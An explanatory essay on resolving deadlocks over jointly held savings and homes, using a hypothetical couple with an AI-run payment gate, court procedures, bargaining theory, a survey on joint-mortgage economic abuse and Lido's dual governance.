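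If they still can't agree, a neutral person could hold the deciding approval. This person would have no power until one of them had formally refused a payment, whereas their accountant would have a permanent vote under a 2-of-3 rule. The couple should choose the neutral person before any dispute and limit the role to the disputed payment. Each of them should see everything the other submits, and the neutral person should have a deadline for deciding, perhaps seven days. They also need a backup in case their first choice is ill or has a conflict of interest. If they want a decision that a court will readily enforce, they should ask a lawyer to write the arrangement as an arbitration agreement.

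Going to court takes much longer. In April to June 2026, the median wait for a trial was 55.9 weeks for claims above the small-claims level and 41 weeks for small claims, according to official figures reported by the Law Gazette. The wait for the larger claims was more than six weeks shorter than a year earlier, but the chair of the Consumer Legal Association said it had worsened since the previous quarter (Legal Futures, *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*). Tom's builder won't hold a slot for a year, and in 2025 it cost £1,000 in court fees to start a £20,000 money claim, before any lawyer's bill.

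Most disputes end before trial. The courts recorded 82,000 defended claims and only 12,000 trials in that quarter, although the two figures largely cover different cases. If Maya and Tom are married, a divorce court would probably deal with their savings and their house together.

### Interpleader

The bank may want to get out of the dispute before the couple do. If it pays Tom and a court later decides that the money was Maya's, it may have to pay again. *Interpleader* lets a holder of money avoid this when it faces rival claims and wants nothing for itself. English court rules now call it a stakeholder application. It generally works like this:

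1. The holder tells the court that it has the money, that two people claim it and that it doesn't take either side.
2. It pays the money into court, or keeps it safe as the court directs.
3. The court releases the holder from further liability for that money.
4. The two claimants argue their case against each other, and the court pays the winner.

Life insurers use interpleader when two people claim the same policy, and an escrow company could use it if Maya and Tom both demanded the £8,000. It protects the holder far more than it helps the claimants, who still have to wait for a court to decide who gets the money. Courts can also let the holder take its legal costs from the money, which would take up a larger share of a small sum like £8,000.

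An AI agent can't bring such a case, because it isn't a legal person and doesn't own or hold the savings. A company that held the couple's money in a wallet for the agent might be able to. A 2-of-2 cryptocurrency wallet has no neutral holder to start the case, so Maya or Tom would have to sue. The agent can still help by giving them both the same complete record of requests, refusals and payments.

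### Selling a house that one owner won't sell

A house is harder to divide than savings, so the law gives co-owners a stronger way to end a deadlock. In England and Wales, section 14 of the *Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996* lets anyone with an interest in co-owned land apply to a court. The court can declare how much each person owns. It can also relieve the trustees, who are usually the legal owners, of a duty to obtain someone's consent, which in effect changes the approval rule for one decision. An order for sale is one of the most common requests, according to Anthony Gold's *What can the court order under sections 14 and 15* (2021).

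Section 15 requires the court to consider the intentions of whoever created the trust, the purpose for which the owners hold the property, the welfare of any child who lives there, and the interests of secured creditors such as a mortgage lender. The court must generally also consider the owners' wishes. If Maya and Tom bought the house as a home for their children, and the children still live there, Tom might have to wait even though he owns half.

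An owner can't block a court-ordered sale by refusing to sign. The law firm Birketts explains that the court can name another person to sign the sale documents if an owner disobeys or can't be found. No court can do the same for a multisignature wallet. After a sale, the court can also adjust the owners' shares, for example to repay one who covered all the mortgage payments. The loser usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs, so the threat of a claim may be enough to get a signature.

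In the United States, a co-owner can generally demand *partition*, where a court either divides the land or orders a sale and divides the money. Partition is usually easier to get than an English order for sale because the co-owner doesn't normally have to give a reason. Exceptions include a form of joint ownership for married couples that neither spouse can usually end alone. For inherited family land, many states have adopted a model law that lets the other relatives buy out the one who wants to sell, at a price based on an independent valuation.

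The couple's rule table needs a line for court orders. If a judge awards Tom £20,000 and the bank is ready to comply, the gate should no longer require Maya's consent. It should accept an order only after a person has confirmed it with the court, because a forged judgment could otherwise be used to bypass her veto.

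## When a veto is abused

Requiring both Maya and Tom to approve a transfer gives them equal formal power, but it favours whoever can wait longer. Suppose Maya needs a deposit for a flat by the end of the month, while Tom is living rent-free at his brother's. He can refuse every split of the savings until she accepts a bad one, without lying, threatening her or touching the money. Economists call this *holding out*, and it looks the same as an honest refusal in the payment gate's records.

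### What it is worth to be able to wait

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of two people who take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. If one rejects an offer, that person makes the next offer in the following round. Neither gets anything until they agree.

Each person has a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much £1 received one round later is worth to them now. Suppose a round lasts a month. Maya's factor is 0.8 because she needs money soon, so £1,000 next month is worth £800 to her now. Tom's is 0.95, so the same £1,000 is worth £950 to him.

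A sensible proposer offers the other person just enough to make waiting pointless. If T is the share Tom keeps when he proposes, and M is the share Maya keeps when she does, then:

1 − T = 0.8 × M

1 − M = 0.95 × T

Solving the two equations gives a general formula, in which d1 is the proposer's discount factor and d2 is the other person's:

proposer's share = (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2)

When Tom proposes, he keeps 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or about 83%, of the £60,000, which is £50,000. When Maya proposes, she keeps 0.05 ÷ 0.24, or about 21%, which leaves him £47,500. The formula doesn't include their fair shares, so he would get the same amounts even if a court would have given them £30,000 each.

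The court is too slow to help her much. £30,000 after the 56-week wait is worth less than £2,000 to her today, so she is better off accepting Tom's £10,000. A faster agent wouldn't help either. If it carried offers back and forth in seconds, it would no longer matter who went first, but Tom would still get about 81%.

In the model, both people calculate perfectly and know how patient the other is, so they agree at once. Real couples can refuse each other for months, partly because neither knows how long the other can last. The exact percentages are therefore only a rough guide, but the model does suggest making it easier for the person who is short of money to wait. The couple's rule table could let each of them draw £1,000 a month for living costs during a dispute and deduct it from that person's final share. If this raised Maya's factor to 0.95, whoever proposed would get only 51%. They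 would have to agree on the allowance beforehand, because Tom would have a strong reason to refuse it once he was holding out.

### What the joint mortgage survey measured

The best evidence of people using a veto this way comes from British joint mortgages, where each borrower is normally liable for the whole debt and both must consent to changes in the contract. *Locked into a mortgage, locked out of my home* (Cartwright, 2024), a study for the charity Surviving Economic Abuse, reports an online survey by the polling firm Opinium of 1,178 UK women who had held a joint mortgage with a partner or ex-partner in the previous two years. One in eight (146) said that a current or former partner had done at least one of eight things the survey asked about.

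| What the partner or ex-partner did | Share of women | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or hindered a change to the mortgage, such as a lower rate | 4% | Refusal |
| Blocked or hindered ending the mortgage after they separated | 3% | Refusal |
| Unreasonably blocked or prolonged a sale | 2% | Refusal |
| Borrowed against the home without her consent or knowledge | 3% | Acting alone |
| Pressured her into taking out the mortgage | 2% | Forced consent |
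| Pressured her to pay more than her agreed share | 3% | Other |
| Made the monthly payments harder, for example by withholding child maintenance | 3% | Other |
| Delayed repossession in order to harm her | 1% | Other |

Only three of the eight items are mainly about refusing. A woman could tick more than one, so the share who reported at least one of those three is between about 4% and 9%. Those three also cover some conduct that isn't a refusal, such as keeping an estate agent out of the house.

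Cartwright scales the one in eight up to more than 750,000 women. In a separate Opinium survey, 23% of 1,028 women had recently held a joint mortgage with a partner or ex-partner. That implies about 6.4 million women across the UK, and 12% of them is 768,000. Sampling error alone could move the total by roughly 150,000 either way. The same calculation gives about 250,000 women for blocked changes to the mortgage.

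The survey has other limits. All its respondents were women, and it didn't include their partners' accounts. Several questions asked whether the partner had acted "deliberately" or "unreasonably", which a respondent can't always know. The survey found that 78% of the 146 women had felt unable to leave their partner or an unsafe home, but this figure covers all eight behaviours, so it doesn't show the effect of refusals alone. The survey also didn't count refusals that protected someone.

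Cartwright's interviews show more clearly how one joint holder's refusal can harm the other. Tina's former partner stopped paying their mortgage and then refused to agree to a new fixed rate. On the lender's variable rate, her payments rose by nearly £500 a month. The Financial Ombudsman told her it couldn't consider her complaint without his consent, because he was a joint holder. After four and a half years, the lender gave her a fixed rate without his agreement, under a new process for victims of economic abuse. By then she was deep in arrears. If a fixed rate would have avoided the whole increase, which is uncertain, the delay cost her up to £27,000.

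Some obstacles that look like a veto have another cause. Sarah's former husband refused to sell their house or to let her pay only the interest on the mortgage. A judge later awarded her the house and ordered his removal from the mortgage, but the lender kept him on it because her income was too low for a loan in her name alone. Removing his veto would have helped her earlier, but it wouldn't have changed the lender's decision.

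### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considered when a lender could act on only one borrower's consent. It said case law already sets out when a lender can make an arrangement with one borrower to pay or settle the debt. Whether the lender can change the contract depends on the lender's terms and the law, and a court may have to resolve a dispute. The FCA thought it had no power to let lenders transfer one owner's share of a home without that owner's consent, and that going further would probably require legislation.

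Lenders have done more to change how they treat victims than to change the consent rule itself. Lenders responsible for almost 90% of mortgage lending have signed a Financial Abuse Code, according to the trade body UK Finance. The newest signatories promised to comply fully by 1 November 2026. The commitments include training staff to recognise abuse and not making victims repeat their story. *Customer-owned banks move to stop products being used for abuse* (Martin, 2026) reported that 23 lenders in Australia were rewriting their terms.

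An insurer can sometimes remove a veto by changing its own contract. Mortgage Soup's *Economic abuse* reports that The Exeter no longer requires both partners' consent to cancel a life insurance policy and has introduced an option to separate joint cover. Splitting a mortgage on one house is much harder than splitting insurance, because two people can each have their own policy.

### The harm of having no veto

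Removing vetoes would help people like Tina but expose others to faster harm. In England, one joint tenant can end a tenancy for both by giving notice. The law firm Anthony Collins explains that this works even if a court has forbidden it. An abuser can therefore make a former partner homeless without her signature. The UK government's *Domestic abusers to be evicted under new landmark housing law* describes a bill, introduced in May 2026, that would close this loophole in social housing.

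Money can also be lost when one person can act alone. *Counting the Cost* (Wilson-Garwood, 2025) reports an Ipsos survey of 2,849 women in the UK, in which 6% said a partner or ex-partner had stolen money from them in the past year. This figure can't be compared directly with the 4% who reported blocked mortgage changes, because the two surveys covered different women and different periods, and much of the stolen money may never have been in a joint account.

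Barbara, another of Cartwright's interviewees, suffered from both problems. Her husband put her in hospital, and she came home to find he had emptied the joint account that paid the mortgage. He had also taken out insurance policies without her consent, and she couldn't cancel them without his. A sensible rule would let either person cancel a shared commitment that the other could make alone.

For savings, having no veto is usually worse than having one that someone abuses. Tom could empty an either-to-sign account in an afternoon and spend the money before Maya found out. If he abuses a veto instead, the £60,000 is still there, and she has time to get help. Tina's case shows that this argument fails if help takes years. The couple should keep the veto for large payments and limit how long either of them can profit from it.

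### Narrower scope, stated reasons and an expiry date

The simplest way to limit a veto is to require both approvals for fewer things. Maya and Tom's rule table already exempts household bills, and they could also let either of them accept a lower interest rate on a debt they already share. But nobody can list every harmless change in advance, and some changes only look harmless. Fixed-rate mortgages often carry a charge for early repayment, so a person who hopes to sell the house soon may have a good reason to refuse a lower rate.

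Requiring a reason would make a spiteful refusal a little harder, but Tom can easily invent a reason. The requirement can also endanger Maya if she is refusing because she is afraid of him. She should be able to refuse without explaining herself, as the consent screen already allows. If she keeps refusing, she could give her reasons to her own adviser or to the neutral person the couple have chosen to settle disputes.

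A refusal could also expire, say after 30 days. If the gate then pays Tom automatically, Maya's veto only delays the payment by a month, and he can make any claim he likes and wait. If the neutral person decides instead, Maya and Tom both have to bargain with that decision in mind.

Rubinstein's example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose Maya and Tom both expect the neutral person to give them £30,000 each in a month. Maya values that at £24,000 today, so she will reject the £10,000 she would otherwise have accepted. If she makes the offer, Tom will accept £28,500, and she keeps £31,500.

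| When Maya can get an outside decision | What she gets if Tom proposes | What she gets if she proposes |
|---|---|---|
| After about 56 weeks, from a court | £10,000 | £12,500 |
| After one month, from the neutral person | £24,000 | £31,500 |

An outside override therefore works mainly by deterring people from abusing a veto, as long as it is quick. But the neutral person can be wrong, biased or easy to charm, and a fast decision leaves less time to find a missing document. For very large sums, the couple might accept a slower decision by two or three people, and rely on the monthly allowance to keep either of them from running out of money.

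### Lido's priced veto

Another way to discourage bad objections is to charge for them. Lido, a cryptocurrency service, built such a system in 2025. Customers deposit ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and Lido *stakes* it, committing it to help run the network in return for rewards. Customers receive a token called stETH that represents their deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido works, so they could approve a change that harms depositors.

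*Dual governance* gives the depositors a way to object. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* describes the steps:

1. LDO holders approve a change, which normally takes effect after about four days.
2. Depositors who object lock their tokens in an escrow contract. Once they have locked 1% of all stETH, the change has to wait for 5 to 45 days, and the wait grows with the amount they lock.
3. If they lock 10%, they can trigger a "rage quit" at the end of that wait. This blocks all changes covered by the system until the locked tokens have left Lido.
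4. The people who leave this way must then wait another 60 to 180 days for their money.

In the discussion published as Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, one user asked whether a depositor could misuse the system to delay a useful change. Someone replied that even a delay requires locking 1% of everything deposited, which is "quite expensive".

Objectors give up less to delay a decision than it sounds, though. Locked tokens keep earning rewards, and according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, depositors can take them back after five hours unless a rage quit has begun. Those who go through with leaving lose much more. It is a good feature of the design that blocking everything requires a greater sacrifice than buying time.

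Lido also has outside overrides. A tiebreaker committee deals with critical deadlocks. If someone finds a serious flaw in the software, four members of a seven-person emergency committee can declare an emergency, and five can then switch dual governance off. That power was due to expire in June 2026, and Lido published a proposal to extend it for a year because AI tools were finding software flaws faster.

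A Lido depositor knows exactly how much she owns, so she can withdraw it and leave the others to do as they please. Maya can't do this while she and Tom disagree about the size of her share, but they could apply the idea to the part they agree on. If Tom accepts that at least £20,000 is hers, the rule table could let her withdraw that amount whenever they reach a deadlock, and let Tom withdraw whatever she accepts is his.

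### Why a price favours the rich

Suppose the gate required anyone who refuses a payment to lock up £2,000 of their own money for a month. With the discount factors used earlier, this would cost Maya £400 and Tom £100, because she needs the money sooner. If she didn't have £2,000, she couldn't veto at all. Lido's depositors can pool their tokens to reach 1%, but Maya has nobody to pool with.

A deposit based on income or wealth would be fairer, but the couple would then have to agree on what each of them is worth, and Tom might hide some of his money. It would be better to charge only after the neutral person has found a refusal unjustified, and to take the money from the refuser's share of the savings, so that neither of them would need cash to object. If Maya's refusal lost Tom his builder, she might owe him the £500 this cost him.

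Even this could frighten her into approving a payment she has good reason to refuse, especially if she can't afford advice on whether she would win. A low cap on the charge would reduce that fear, but it would also make it cheaper for a rich partner to hold out.

### Losing the veto after bad faith

The housing bill goes further by removing the power itself. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Social Housing Bill*, it would allow an abusive joint tenant to be blocked from giving valid notice, and would require the court to transfer the abuser's interest to the victim and any other non-abusive joint tenants instead of making a possession order.

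Maya and Tom could write a milder version into their rule table. If the neutral person found that one of them had refused in bad faith, that owner's right to approve would pass to somebody neutral for six months. As with a finding of incapacity, it shouldn't pass to the other co-owner, who would then have too much to gain from proving bad faith. The owner who lost the veto would still own the same share.

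This limit depends on someone correctly finding that a veto has been abused. An abuser may be calm and organised, with plenty of documents, while the person he has frightened gives a confused account. He can also make repeated unreasonable requests, then present her refusals as proof that she is obstructive. False dispute notices raise the same difficulty, but a wrong finding about a veto does more lasting harm because it also removes her protection against later payments.

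### Should the agent call a refusal abusive?

The main arguments for letting the agent judge are its speed and the harm that delay can do. It may have months of requests and replies to compare, and could notice that Tom refuses only in the week before Maya's rent is due, or that he attaches a condition unrelated to the money. When Annie, another woman in Cartwright's study, used a solicitor to force the sale of her home, her former partner responded by seeking unsupervised contact with their children, whom she believed he would harm. A capable model could recognise a similar threat in Tom's messages within seconds. Leaving the decision to people can mean a long wait, as Tina's four and a half years show, and the agent would be enforcing Tom's refusals in the meantime.

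But the agent sees only what passes through it. Tom's refusals might coincide with Maya's rent being due because that is when she asks for money. A condition he attaches could be reasonable, such as that she repay what she has already taken. Both of them would also have a reason to mislead the agent, as in any dispute it decides, and a frightened person might stop confiding in it.

Even an accurate agent would often accuse the wrong person if abuse were uncommon. Suppose one refusal in ten is abusive, and the agent flags 90% of abusive refusals and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, it would flag 90 abusive and 90 honest ones. If a flag released the money, half of those payments would override an honest objection. These figures are invented, and the mortgage survey can't provide real ones because it counted women rather than refusals.

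If a flag only brings in the neutral person, the same error rate is much easier to accept. The 90 false alarms would lead to some fees and delays, but nobody would lose a veto. The agent should therefore be allowed to flag a pattern, but not to release a payment or take away an approval because of it. The couple can also let either partner bring in the neutral person without a flag, since the agent will miss some abuse.

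The agent should pass on a record that someone else can check: the dates and amounts, the exact words of any condition, and the losses each refusal caused. It should leave out the label "abusive", which might influence the neutral person before they read the messages. It should also leave out private conversations with the agent, unless the person who wrote them agrees. If the record suggests that one of the parties is in danger, the agent should contact that person's adviser first, because telling both sides at once could warn the abuser.
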